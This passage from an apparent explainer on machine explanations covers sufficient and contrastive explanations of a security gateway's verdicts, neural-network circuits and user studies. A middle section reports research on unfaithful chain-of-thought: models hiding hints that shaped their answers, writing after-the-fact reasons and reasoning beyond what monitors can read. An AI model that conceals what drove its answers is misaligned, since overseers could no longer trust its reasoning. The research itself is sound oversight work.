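The flagpole problem fully applies when an overseer treats an explanation of the verdict as an explanation of what the verdict is about. Suppose the company has a second classifier, which flags an agent as hijacked if the agent makes many failed login attempts and works at unusual hours. The classifier infers the hijacking from its effects, just as someone might work out a flagpole's height from its shadow. {Many failed logins, unusual hours} correctly explains why the classifier flagged the agent, but doesn't explain how an intruder took control of it. If an overseer limits the agent's login attempts and restricts it to office hours, the classifier will stop flagging the agent, but the intruder will still control it.

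Doctors face the same risk with a system that diagnoses an infection partly from a fever. Lowering the patient's temperature may change the diagnosis without curing the infection. If it does, the fever counts as a cause of the diagnosis by Woodward's test. Before she acts, the overseer has to ask whether changing a cited fact would change the verdict and whether it would also change the condition being judged.

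Inputs can also affect one another. White and d'Avila Garcez report an argument by Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues that advice about what to change often fails for this reason. Suppose a lender tells a declined applicant that its system would have approved her with $3,000 more income. She changes jobs for the higher pay, and the system declines her again because she has only just started the new job. The explanation was correct about the system, which would have approved her if only her income had changed. Avoiding this mistake requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, which Karimi and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available.

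### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can reverse the direction in its own explanation by settling on a verdict first and then writing premises that lead to it. Many models write a *chain of thought*, a stretch of working text, before they answer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how companies typically use one model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and this text. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government research body.)

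Suppose the company replaces the gateway's program with a language model. The model blocks a request and writes that the payload contained credentials, that the destination was external and that company policy forbids this combination. Even if all three premises are true, and all three are needed to entail the block, the model may have blocked the request because an example in its instructions showed a block for the same department.

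Researchers test whether the facts a model cites produced its verdict by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and argued for it without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing. It added hints about the answer to the questions, and the models often used a hint without disclosing it.

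*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger test with 12 reasoning models. In 10,276 responses where a hint had influenced the answer, the chain of thought explicitly acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. They come from a Claude Sonnet model acting as judge, while a different grading procedure gave an average of 82.6%.

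An overseer may see only the final answer, which is less informative. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the thinking and in the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have learned of the hint in about a third of the cases, and someone who read the thinking in about 88%. The second figure may overstate how often the thinking disclosed reliance on the hint, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a model can mention a hint without saying that it relied on it.

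Planted hints are artificial, but similar behaviour occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that answered "no" to both questions in pairs that should get different answers, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The models changed their arguments to fit, sometimes changing the facts they cited from one question to the other. Faulty recall could explain some of this, but the researchers found the pattern too systematic for that to be the only cause.

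*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models' internal activity. Researchers could read a model's final answer from this activity before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activity, the answer changed, which suggests that the activity was a cause of the answer and not just a sign of it. When they steered a model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes wrote false premises to support the answer and sometimes wrote true premises that didn't entail it. Often the premises were false and also didn't entail the answer.

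An overseer can catch false premises by checking the facts and bad inferences by checking the logic. Neither check helps if the model settled early on an answer that happens to be correct, since it can then write true premises that entail that answer. This is the hardest case for an overseer who wants to know what produced the verdict, and it is also the case in which the written reasons would pass as a minimal sufficient explanation.

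Judging a model's reasoning by its content doesn't settle whether it produced the answer either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares a score based on the concepts in a model's reasoning with the measured effect of the reasoning on the answer. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model, the two were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on three sets of questions. In one example, the reasoning pointed to option B, but the model answered D.

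Written reasoning can nevertheless drive an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' thinking and reliably changed their answers. When asked to explain those answers, the models seldom mentioned the inserted text. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in only 17.9% of cases when the insertion was blatantly inappropriate. Asking a model why it blocked a request is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

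### Reasoning that nobody can read

A model that can't solve a problem without notes has to do some of its reasoning in them. Recent models can do much more without notes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes or less.

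*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. The researchers gave Astra 37 sets of tasks and told it to give its final answer at once, without planning or checking. They estimate that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.5 was three minutes. The new estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets. To keep the estimate from reaching many hours, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that the model would fail all of them.

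In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing it down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models can both make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contains. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but Wang and colleagues expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with initial training and urges developers to publish their own measurements.

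If a model can decide without notes, we have one less reason to trust the notes it does write, although it may still use them. A person could judge most requests at the gateway within a few minutes, so a model like Astra could plausibly reach a verdict before writing anything, and the reasons it then writes may have contributed nothing to that verdict.

Reading the chain of thought is still worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors given the chain of thought do better than monitors given only a model's actions, and that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. Developers may also be able to make chains of thought easier to monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. They tried it on three models whose chains of thought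 had become harder to monitor, through compression, training against a monitor or fine-tuning on synthetic documents, and monitoring improved for all three. In models without such damage, the reasoning became more relevant to the final answer.

Their reward uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so, like the law that connects the flagpole and its shadow, it doesn't show which one produced the other. A model could in principle score well by choosing its answer first and then writing text that reveals it. Such text would help a monitor that has to predict a harmful output, but not an engineer who wants to know what caused the output.

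To learn whether a cited fact mattered, an overseer can change the fact and run the model again. If the language model at the gateway cites credentials as its reason for blocking a request, she can send the same request with a harmless payload. If the model still blocks it, something else was enough to produce the verdict. If the model passes it, the payload mattered, and she can restore the credentials and the personal data separately to see which brings back the block. She should also change facts that the model didn't mention, such as the department, because they may also have affected the verdict and the written explanation won't help her find them. A language model may give different verdicts on the same request, so she should run each version several times.

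### Justifying a verdict and explaining it

A person who asks "Why did you block this?" may want to know what led to the block or whether there were good grounds for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in ordinary English, explaining a decision can mean justifying it, and that theories of scientific explanation were never about explanation in that sense. The backward deduction about the flagpole is a good justification, because someone who has measured the shadow and the sun's angle has good reason to believe that the pole is 10 metres high. A falling barometer also gives a sailor good grounds for expecting a storm.

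An overseer who has to judge a particular verdict mainly needs a justification. A proof is no worse because the mathematician guessed the theorem first, and a live password in the payload is a reason to block the request even if the model identified it only after reaching its verdict. But a model defending an answer it has already chosen may leave out facts that count against it, as happened when models argued for "no" on both questions of a pair, so the overseer should look for those facts herself. It takes experiments to find out whether justifications help people detect errors.

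Prediction doesn't always require causes either. The barometer predicts well as long as nobody tampers with it, and any sufficient set is enough to predict the verdict in the cases it covers. Causes matter when something changes. If the company retrains its credentials detector, someone who knows only which facts have accompanied blocks so far can't tell what the gateway will do next.

For repairs, nothing but a causal explanation will do, because the engineer has to fix the component that produced the error.

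A person who wants to contest a verdict needs to know both the grounds that could justify it and the facts that produced it. An employer might have good grounds for rejecting April, the job applicant whom a biased system turned down, even though those grounds had nothing to do with her rejection. If the employer tells her only the grounds, she can dispute them but can't discover the discrimination. Having a human write the reasons wouldn't remove this risk. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites experiments that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, in which healthy people explained their preferences with plausible reasons that hadn't guided their choices. A personnel manager who sincerely explains why he followed the system's recommendation may also be mistaken about his own reasons, so an auditor would do well to compare his decisions on applicants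 who differ only in the suspect feature.

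## Show the other sufficient reasons and what would change the verdict

An explanation can cite the facts that really produced a block and still mislead an overseer about how to lift it. Suppose the gateway's designer runs the deletion algorithm on the blocked request in the order credentials, personal data, destination, authorisation:

| Check | Fact to drop | Facts left without it | Still sufficient? | Result |
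|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | credentials | personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation | Yes | Drop |
| 2 | personal data | external destination, no elevated authorisation | No: harmless data passes | Keep |
| 3 | external destination | personal data, no elevated authorisation | No: personal data to an internal service passes | Keep |
| 4 | no elevated authorisation | personal data, external destination | No: personal data from an authorised agent passes | Keep |

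The algorithm returns {personal data, external destination, no elevated authorisation} and leaves out the credentials. An overseer reads this, decides the transfer is legitimate, and grants the agent elevated authorisation. The gateway blocks the request again because the payload still contains credentials.

Every fact she read was true, and the guarantee depended on all of them. But the explanation covered only what was enough to keep the block in place. To release the request, she had to know what would lift the block, which required knowing the other sufficient set too.

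### From sufficient sets to changes that reverse the verdict

The complete reason for the block contains both kinds of information:

external destination AND (credentials OR (personal data AND no elevated authorisation))

Multiplying out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra, gives a list of alternatives joined by OR:

(credentials AND external destination) OR (personal data AND external destination AND no elevated authorisation)

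Each alternative is a minimal sufficient explanation. The same formula can also be written as a list of requirements joined by AND:

external destination AND (credentials OR personal data) AND (credentials OR no elevated authorisation)

The block stands only while the request meets all three requirements, so breaking any one of them releases it. To break "credentials OR personal data", the sender has to remove both. The three requirements therefore give three contrastive explanations:

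- {external destination}: send the payload to an internal service.
- {credentials, personal data}: remove both from the payload.
- {credentials, no elevated authorisation}: remove the credentials and grant the agent authorisation.

Computer scientists call this relationship a *hitting-set duality*. One set "hits" another if they share at least one member. Every contrastive explanation is a minimal set that hits all the minimal sufficient explanations (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026, *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*). The reverse also holds, so anyone with the full list of one kind can work out the other.

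The search for a smallest explanation already relied on half of this: a change that reverses the verdict must alter at least one fact in every sufficient set. The other half is that if a group of facts includes at least one from every sufficient set, some change to that group will reverse the verdict. This is because the facts outside the group contain no complete sufficient set, so they can't guarantee the verdict.

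At the gateway, the external destination is in both sufficient sets, so changing it to an internal one is enough to change the verdict. If the destination stays external, we would have to remove the credentials and also either remove the personal data or grant the missing authorisation. Granting authorisation alone didn't help because {credentials, external destination} was still sufficient.

A yes-or-no fact can change in only one way, but a fact such as a grade average can change in several. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant whom a university's classifier rejects. She scored below 1450 on the SAT, has a medium grade average, and failed both the essay and the interview. One contrastive explanation is {medium grade average, failed essay}. If she passes the essay and raises her average to high, the classifier admits her. If she passes the essay but her average falls to low, it still rejects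 her, though for a different reason. The explanation guarantees only that some change to these two facts will get her admitted, so a designer should state the change as well as the facts.

The direction also matters when there are more than two verdicts. Suppose the gateway could hold a request for review as well as pass or block it. A change that ends the block might only get the request held, not passed. Darwiche and Ji solve this by asking why the verdict was not "pass" and computing the contrastive explanations of that.

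### Summarising a long list

Two explanations are easy to show side by side, but a case can have far more. If a verdict requires at least one fact from each of ten pairs, and all twenty facts are present, each minimal sufficient explanation contains one fact from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. The complete reason can be written with ten brackets, one for each pair, and the contrastive explanations are the ten pairs themselves.

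For a decision tree, a program can write down the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the tree. Darwiche and Ji prove that there are at most as many contrastive explanations as there are end points in the tree with a different verdict. They also give a fast method for listing the shortest ones, so finding what would change the verdict can take less computation than finding the shortest reason for it. For a random forest or a neural network, someone must first convert the model into a suitable logical form, and that step may take the most computation.

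Even a complete reason may not reveal the system's whole rule, because it covers only cases that share at least one sufficient reason with this one. The blocked request happens to meet both of the gateway's conditions, so its complete reason matches the entire blocking rule. For a request with credentials but no personal data, the complete reason would be only "credentials AND external destination", and an overseer would learn nothing from it about the rule on personal data.

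Nested brackets are also hard to read. At the gateway, a designer could put the same content into words:

> The gateway blocked this request because it would have sent credentials outside the company. The request would also have sent personal data outside without authorisation, which is enough on its own for a block. The gateway will release the request if it goes to an internal service, or if you remove the credentials and either remove the personal data or get authorisation to send it.

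Another way to summarise the explanations is *formal feature attribution*, which Cuartas Granada and colleagues use. It scores each fact by the share of minimal sufficient explanations that contain it. Luna, the applicant with the rich hometown, had four explanations for her admission. Her hometown scores 100%, the entrance exam 75%, good grades and work experience 50% each, and having applied before 25%. The scores show that only her hometown appears in all four.

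However, the scores don't show which facts occur together in an explanation. For the blocked request, the destination scores 100% and the other three facts score 50% each. A different gateway could produce the same scores with the explanations {no elevated authorisation, external destination} and {credentials, personal data, external destination}. An overseer could release the request at that gateway by granting authorisation and removing the personal data, but at the real gateway the credentials would still block it. The scores also give the real gateway's two explanations the same weight, although {credentials, external destination} settles twice as many cases as the longer one. The program has to find all the explanations before it can count them, so the method is slowest when there are many, which is also when a summary would help most.

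Cuartas Granada and colleagues call these scores an unbiased measure of influence, and the scores do avoid one bias, the arbitrary choice of a single explanation. The researchers illustrate this bias with *finite automata*, simple programs that read a string one character at a time and are used to inspect network traffic. One of them accepts the string "bbbbb". Someone following its steps will see it reach an accepting state after the first two letters and may take those as the reason. But having "b" as the third letter is also enough on its own to guarantee that the automaton accepts a five-letter string.

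### Minimal circuits inside a network

Engineers who look inside a neural network face the same problem, with components instead of facts. A *circuit* is a part of a network, such as a group of neurons and their connections, that can produce a certain behaviour on its own. Many researchers search for small circuits with a version of the deletion algorithm, in which they remove components and check whether the remaining ones still behave like the full network.

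Adding a component to a sufficient circuit can make it insufficient, whereas adding a fact to a sufficient set of facts about a case never does. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give a toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. A network should output the value of its second input. One component passes on that value, two others each pass on the first input, and the network combines the three signals so that equal ones cancel out. This three-component circuit works, and removing any one component breaks it. But removing both identical components leaves one that still gives the correct output. An engineer who tested removing only one component at a time would call the three-component circuit minimal.

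Hadad and colleagues prove that deletion avoids this trap if enlarging a working circuit never breaks it. They also show that this condition holds under a stricter test, which requires the circuit to keep working whatever values the removed components take within a wide enough range. Such guarantees are slow to compute. For a network that classifies small pictures, certifying that a circuit would withstand small changes to the input took about 50 minutes, while a method that tries sample inputs took a quarter of a second. But fewer than half of the quick method's circuits withstood those changes.

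The order of deletion matters here too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC, a well-known method that deletes connections one at a time, on the small language model GPT-2. When they changed only the order in which ACDC visited certain components within each layer, it returned substantially different circuits.

They then deliberately searched for alternatives. The task was to complete sentences such as "After Alice and Bob left, Bob gave the keys to", where the right answer is Alice. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network. Each circuit completed every test sentence correctly with all other connections switched off, and the two shared only 96 connections.

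Presenting either circuit as the only mechanism would therefore be a mistake, but they are not fully interchangeable. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, including most of the second, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance. The few connections the circuits share may be essential.

Evidence for this comes from three connections that Chen and colleagues found by comparing many circuits. The three alone gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. The network evidently needs at least two of the three, though Chen and colleagues' conclusion that no single component is indispensable is true of each connection separately. With all three barred, the search found good circuits for each of two sentence patterns, but none for both patterns together.

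Some components take over only when others fail. Chen and colleagues recount how Wang and colleagues discovered backup *attention heads* in GPT-2 in 2022. Attention heads carry information from one word to another, and the backup heads stay largely inactive until someone disables the heads that normally do the task. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues called similar compensation the "hydra effect". In a gateway that checks for personal data first, the credentials check is a similar backup. An engineer who disables the personal-data check will see the gateway block the request anyway, and may wrongly conclude that the disabled check played no part in the original block.

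Removal is a poor test when components work in parallel. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a finding by Heimersheim and Nanda that helps explain why. Researchers can corrupt part of a working network and see whether the behaviour stops, or restore part of a corrupted network and see whether the behaviour returns. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting them one at a time reveals neither, but restoring them one at a time reveals both. If the behaviour needs every component in a chain, restoring them one at a time misses most of them, but corrupting them one at a time reveals them all. An engineer who doesn't know how the components are arranged should try both tests.

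*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measures how often alternatives occur. It builds on a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons made a language model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz put similar two-step questions to three small models, chose twelve influential neurons for each question, and tested all 4,096 combinations of them. Each test overwrote the neurons in one combination with the values they take when the model answers only the first step, such as naming the film's main character.

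Overwriting all twelve neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, and overwriting twelve random neurons never did. Overwriting between one and eight neurons was enough to change it. In 17 of the 28 cases, there were two groups with no neuron in common, and overwriting either one changed the answer. These groups are like contrastive explanations, which identify changes that reverse a result. Any set of neurons that guarantees the original answer must therefore include at least one from each group.

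Alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was more confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between the two after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirmation. The study also identified the separate groups from the models' internal scores, without checking that the models would write the other answer.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that the choice of filler also matters inside a network. Setting twelve neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, but giving them the values they had for questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The neurons had nearly the same values whatever the question, so although the model depended on them, there was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

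Some circuits have no replacement that is easy to find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) located circuits for the concept of animacy in four models, removed them and repeated the search. It found no strong, compact backup in any of the models. The paper acknowledges that the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections, but the result is a reason to look for alternatives in each case rather than assume they exist.

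### What people ask for after one explanation

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) introduced the term in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* and also showed such explanations to people. Their system recommends university courses using a *Markov decision process*, a model for choosing a series of actions with uncertain results to maximize expected reward. The value of a recommendation is a sum of terms. Each term multiplies the reward for an outcome, such as completing a degree requirement, by how often the student can expect to reach it.

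Khan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if the terms it includes are enough to prove that the recommendation beats every alternative, even if each omitted outcome earned the lowest possible reward. Suppose a recommendation is worth 90 points, in terms of 50, 30 and 10, the next-best option is worth 70, and the lowest reward is zero. The first two terms add up to 80, so the system can leave out the third. They call a sufficient explanation minimal if no other has fewer terms, which is stricter than the usual requirement that no term can be removed. Of the 182 explanations they computed for course advice, 134 had one term and 48 had two.

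They then recruited 37 computer science students. Each student saw three computed explanations and two that human advisers had written, so the computed ones received 111 ratings:

| Response to a computed explanation | Share of the 111 ratings |
|---|---|
| Understood it without any other information | 59% |
| Believed it was accurate | 76% |
| Said it gave them extra information that helped them decide | 71% |
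| Wanted information beyond what it contained | 69% |

The last figure doesn't show that the explanations were incomplete, because many students wanted the system to consider their interests and career plans, which would require a different model. But most of the students who couldn't understand an explanation unaided wanted to know where its probabilities came from or to see the figures for other courses. Throughout the study, students asked why one choice was better than another, especially when they preferred something the system hadn't recommended.

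The explanation had already proved that the recommended courses beat every alternative, but the students wanted a comparison with the particular one they had in mind. Khan and colleagues added this by showing the same terms for the student's preferred courses. This took little extra work because the system had already calculated the figures. In 26 of the 111 ratings, the student at first disagreed with the recommendation, and in nine of those the original explanation changed the student's mind. We can't tell from the study whether those nine decisions were better as a result.

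Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) tested contrasts directly in *Influence of Context on Users' Views about Explanations for Decision-Tree Predictions*. In their first study, 83 people judged predictions about either childcare places or customers leaving a telephone company. They guessed each outcome, saw the prediction, and then compared two explanations. The basic one gave the path through the decision tree, and the other also addressed something the reader might have expected. In one case, a child who already had good childcare got a priority place. The longer explanation was that children with good childcare usually go on the waiting list, but those in average health whose parents have demanding jobs almost always get priority.

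In the childcare study, participants preferred the contrastive explanation 112 times and the basic one 45 times. In the telephone customer study, they preferred the contrastive one 117 times and the basic one 78 times. The other responses favoured both or neither. The preference in the telephone study came from cases where the prediction differed from the participant's own guess. In the childcare study, it held whether or not the prediction matched their guess, but when it did match, participants also rated the contrastive explanations as containing more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material.

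The second study gave 89 people profiles of patients with a high or low predicted risk of heart disease. With each profile, participants received a basic explanation and the goal of understanding, changing or keeping the prediction. They then chose at least three follow-up questions. The question "Which factor changes would lead to a different prediction?" ranked first for understanding and changing the prediction, and second for keeping it. For people trying to change the prediction, the answer scored 6.27 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 5.12 for the basic explanation. For the other two goals, no type of explanation was clearly more useful than the rest.

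The study linked each goal to a single profile, so features of the profile may have influenced the choices. In both studies the basic explanation was a path through a tree, which can contain redundant conditions, so the comparison wasn't with a minimal sufficient explanation. The participants were also role-playing and giving opinions, so their answers show what people want to know, but not whether knowing it improves their decisions.

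### Reporting what would reverse a verdict

The EU Court of Justice has suggested that information about what would change a decision may be enough for people who contest it. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer the extent to which different data would have led to a different result could be clear enough, but providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be.

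The Court offered this as an example and didn't require it in every case. A company that follows the example by changing one item at a time could still mislead people. For the blocked request, a list of single changes would suggest that only the destination matters, so the list has to include combinations of changes.

A system called VERDICT combines reasons with reversing conditions. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes how it decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical conditions, and a solver then derives the verdict. The system reports three things alongside it:

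- the derivation, which shows how the verdict follows from the rules and the record;
- the assumptions, such as a value that the system had to fill in because a test result was missing;
- the "pivotal conditions", a smallest set of conditions whose change would reverse the verdict.

The solver finds the pivotal conditions by holding the trial's rules fixed and looking for the fewest facts about the patient that would have to change to reverse the verdict. The result is a smallest contrastive explanation. For numbers, VERDICT reports the requirement, such as a minimum level of kidney function, rather than the particular value the solver tried. This avoids the problem of the applicant who changed her grades in the wrong direction.

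The smallest change may not be one that anyone can make. At the gateway, this method would return {external destination}, which doesn't help if the request is meant to send files to an outside auditor. If the designer set the solver to keep the destination fixed as well, it would return one of the two-fact changes. Maruf and colleagues similarly excluded age and gender from their advice about heart disease.

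The researchers also used pivotal conditions to test language models that match patients to trials directly. When a model declared a patient ineligible, they edited the record to remove the obstacles it had cited and ran the model again. The six versions they tested changed their verdict in only 27% to 65% of cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts were due to faulty edits, since a clinician who audited a sample judged only about 80% of the edits valid. Even so, the results suggest that a patient who dealt with every obstacle such a model listed would often be refused again.

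The conditions VERDICT gives for reversing its verdict always do so in the logical version of the case, but they may not in the real one. If the language model misreads the record, the solver will reason correctly from a false premise. On one benchmark, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answer in 59 of 363 cases. In 31 of them it had filled in missing information differently from what the benchmark implied, and in 10 it had misread the text. Listing the assumptions lets an overseer spot a wrong one and correct it. At the gateway, a comparable assumption would be that an encrypted attachment contains no personal data.

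A clinician who didn't know which system wrote each explanation preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 comparisons with one language-model system and in 11 of 16 with another. VERDICT lost three of these 32 comparisons and tied the rest. The clinician clearly preferred VERDICT's explanations, but we can't tell from these comparisons which of the three kinds of information was responsible.

### When one reason is enough

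An overseer needs only one good reason to uphold a verdict. If she opens the payload, finds a live password and confirms that the destination is external, she can leave the block in place without knowing about the personal data. But to release the request, she has to deal with every sufficient reason for blocking it. The defence of single explanations is therefore strong only for confirming verdicts.

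A second reason can still help her uphold a block if she can't check the facts herself. In the earlier example, the credentials label was wrong one time in five and the personal-data label one time in a hundred. If those errors are independent, both labels are wrong only once in 500 cases, so with both explanations she can be 99.8% confident that at least one sufficient reason is true, compared with 80% with the credentials explanation alone.

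A single explanation also suits someone who wants a verdict to stay as it is. In the study by Maruf and colleagues, people who wanted to keep a prediction most often asked which changes would leave it the same, and a sufficient set answers that question. Their results for expected verdicts also support giving a single explanation, since a contrast adds less when nobody is surprised.

The designer may not know whether an overseer will uphold a verdict or overturn it, but warning the overseer that other reasons exist takes little extra work. After finding one minimal sufficient explanation, a program can return to the full list of facts, leave out each cited fact in turn, and check whether the rest are still sufficient. If they are, another explanation exists that doesn't use that fact. If they never are, the explanation is the only one, because any other would have to omit at least one of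 its facts. For {credentials, external destination}, this takes two checks. The other three facts guarantee the block without the credentials, so the overseer should see a second reason before she tries to release the request.

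## Choose the length and show the missing steps

An overseer can have every sufficient reason in front of her and still not see how any of them leads to the verdict. Suppose the company's policy counts a file ending in ".pem" as a private key, a private key as credentials, and a supplier's server as an external destination even if the company rents it. Then {.pem file, supplier's server} is a minimal sufficient explanation of a block. It is as short as {credentials, external destination}, but many readers wouldn't see why it justifies the block. A sufficient set lists premises without the steps that connect them to the verdict, so readers would have to work out for themselves that the payload contains credentials and that the destination is external.

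### When every premise is on the page

The closest evidence on whether people can do this comes from *ontologies*, formal knowledge bases that define the terms of a field such as medicine and how they relate. Each statement in an ontology is an *axiom*. Automated reasoners draw conclusions from the axioms, and when a conclusion is surprising, the ontology's editors want to know where it came from. For an ontology O and a conclusion α, a *justification* is a minimal set of axioms J ⊆ O that entails α, meaning that no smaller part of J entails it.

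A justification resembles a minimal sufficient explanation, but its axioms also give the reader the rules, which an explanation of a classifier's verdict usually leaves out. If people struggle with justifications, overseers who don't have the rule are unlikely to do better.

Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, give an example with five axioms:

- Every cell culture contains a cell and contains only cells.
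- Every cell culture is a material object.
- Every material object contains an atom.
- Every cell is a compound.
- Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

Together these axioms entail that there are no cell cultures. Each one looks reasonable, and the conclusion needs all of them, so an editor can't tell from the justification which one to correct. A proof supplies the missing steps. Every cell culture is a material object, so it contains an atom. It contains only cells, so that atom is a cell. A biologist who reads this can see the mistake. Whoever wrote the first axiom presumably wasn't thinking about the atoms inside the cells.

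The proof also doesn't need all of the first axiom. It uses "contains only cells" but never "contains a cell". Minimality applies to whole axioms, just as it applied to the whole label "hexed salt".

*In the Head of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues) describes a justification as a proof with a single step. It points out that axioms don't always imply what readers expect. For instance, "Every A has only rs that are Bs" doesn't imply that an A has any r at all. Similarly, "all files in the payload are encrypted" is true of a payload with no files. Proofs can also be too long, with steps that only turn "B and C" into "C and B".

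In 2011, Matthew Horridge and colleagues proposed a measure of how hard justifications are to understand and tested it with people. *The Shape of EL Proofs* (2025) still uses a measure of this kind to score each step of a proof, and also measures the proof's size, depth and branching. A short proof can therefore score badly if one of its steps is hard.

### How people cope with proofs

Borgwardt and colleagues tested the cell culture proof and three others on 16 students who had some training in logic. Each student talked through all four proofs, two as trees of formulas and two as text. In each format, one proof was detailed and the other was condensed by merging or omitting easy steps. The students rated the condensed proofs as easier in both formats, and ranked the detailed text as the hardest to understand. But the condensed proofs still showed intermediate conclusions, so the result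 only supports cutting easy steps. The researchers didn't test bare justifications, because they had chosen conclusions that needed more explanation.

Alrabbaa and colleagues also report three larger online studies. In one, 101 people decided which statements followed from a list of axioms and which fitted a gap in a proof. More than half had never worked with propositional logic. They averaged 16 correct answers out of 24, and the rest were wrong or "I do not know". Scores on a general reasoning test explained 30% of the variation. In direct comparisons, most people preferred short, tree-shaped proofs, but they didn't answer more questions correctly with the formats they preferred. The researchers also did not find that people with different levels of logical ability understood different formats better.

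Specialists disagree too. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often work with description logics, the formal languages behind many ontologies. On one task, six found a condensed proof easier than a detailed proof, one found the opposite, and three saw no difference.

Overseers who know the field may not need fewer steps. *In the Heart of the Beholder*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, tested the effect of background knowledge on 95 people. Each person studied two proofs about invented worlds, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. Before one of the proofs, they watched a video covering the background to about half its steps. The proofs started folded up, and participants clicked to open the steps they needed. The video made no significant difference to the number of clicks,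 the time taken, the perceived difficulty or the answers to the comprehension questions.

This is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter. A short video may not make someone an expert, and the comprehension test was easy, with 80 of the 95 making no mistakes. Interviews with seven more people, who all knew some logic, showed that they could pass the test without looking at the proof. Some opened steps they had already learned about because they doubted the video. An overseer may want to check familiar steps for the same reason, so designers should collapse such steps rather than delete them.

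### Which steps to keep

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, investigated which parts of a proof readers miss. Their explanations came from a reasoning system that detects events such as illegal fishing from ship-tracking data and written reports. They shortened its proofs in three ways and asked 111 people to rate shorter and longer versions side by side:

- **Trivial logic:** Removing restatements and steps that merely join facts with "and" made no significant difference. About 65% of participants found nothing helpful in the longer version.
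- **Background knowledge:** Removing facts such as "35 degrees is greater than 25 degrees" also made no significant difference as long as the linking rules stayed in. But some participants missed the humidity level in an explanation of thunderstorm asthma.
- **Linking rules:** Removing the rules that connect premises to conclusions lowered the ratings.

Five people with a defence background gave similar answers. One noted that the system's technical definition of "illegal fishing activities" doesn't require any fish, so the conclusion made little sense without the definition. A bare sufficient set omits rules like this definition. The participants only rated the explanations, so the study doesn't show whether the rules helped them make better decisions.

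For the request with the .pem file, a designer could put the conclusion and its rule first, with the steps below for anyone who wants to open them:

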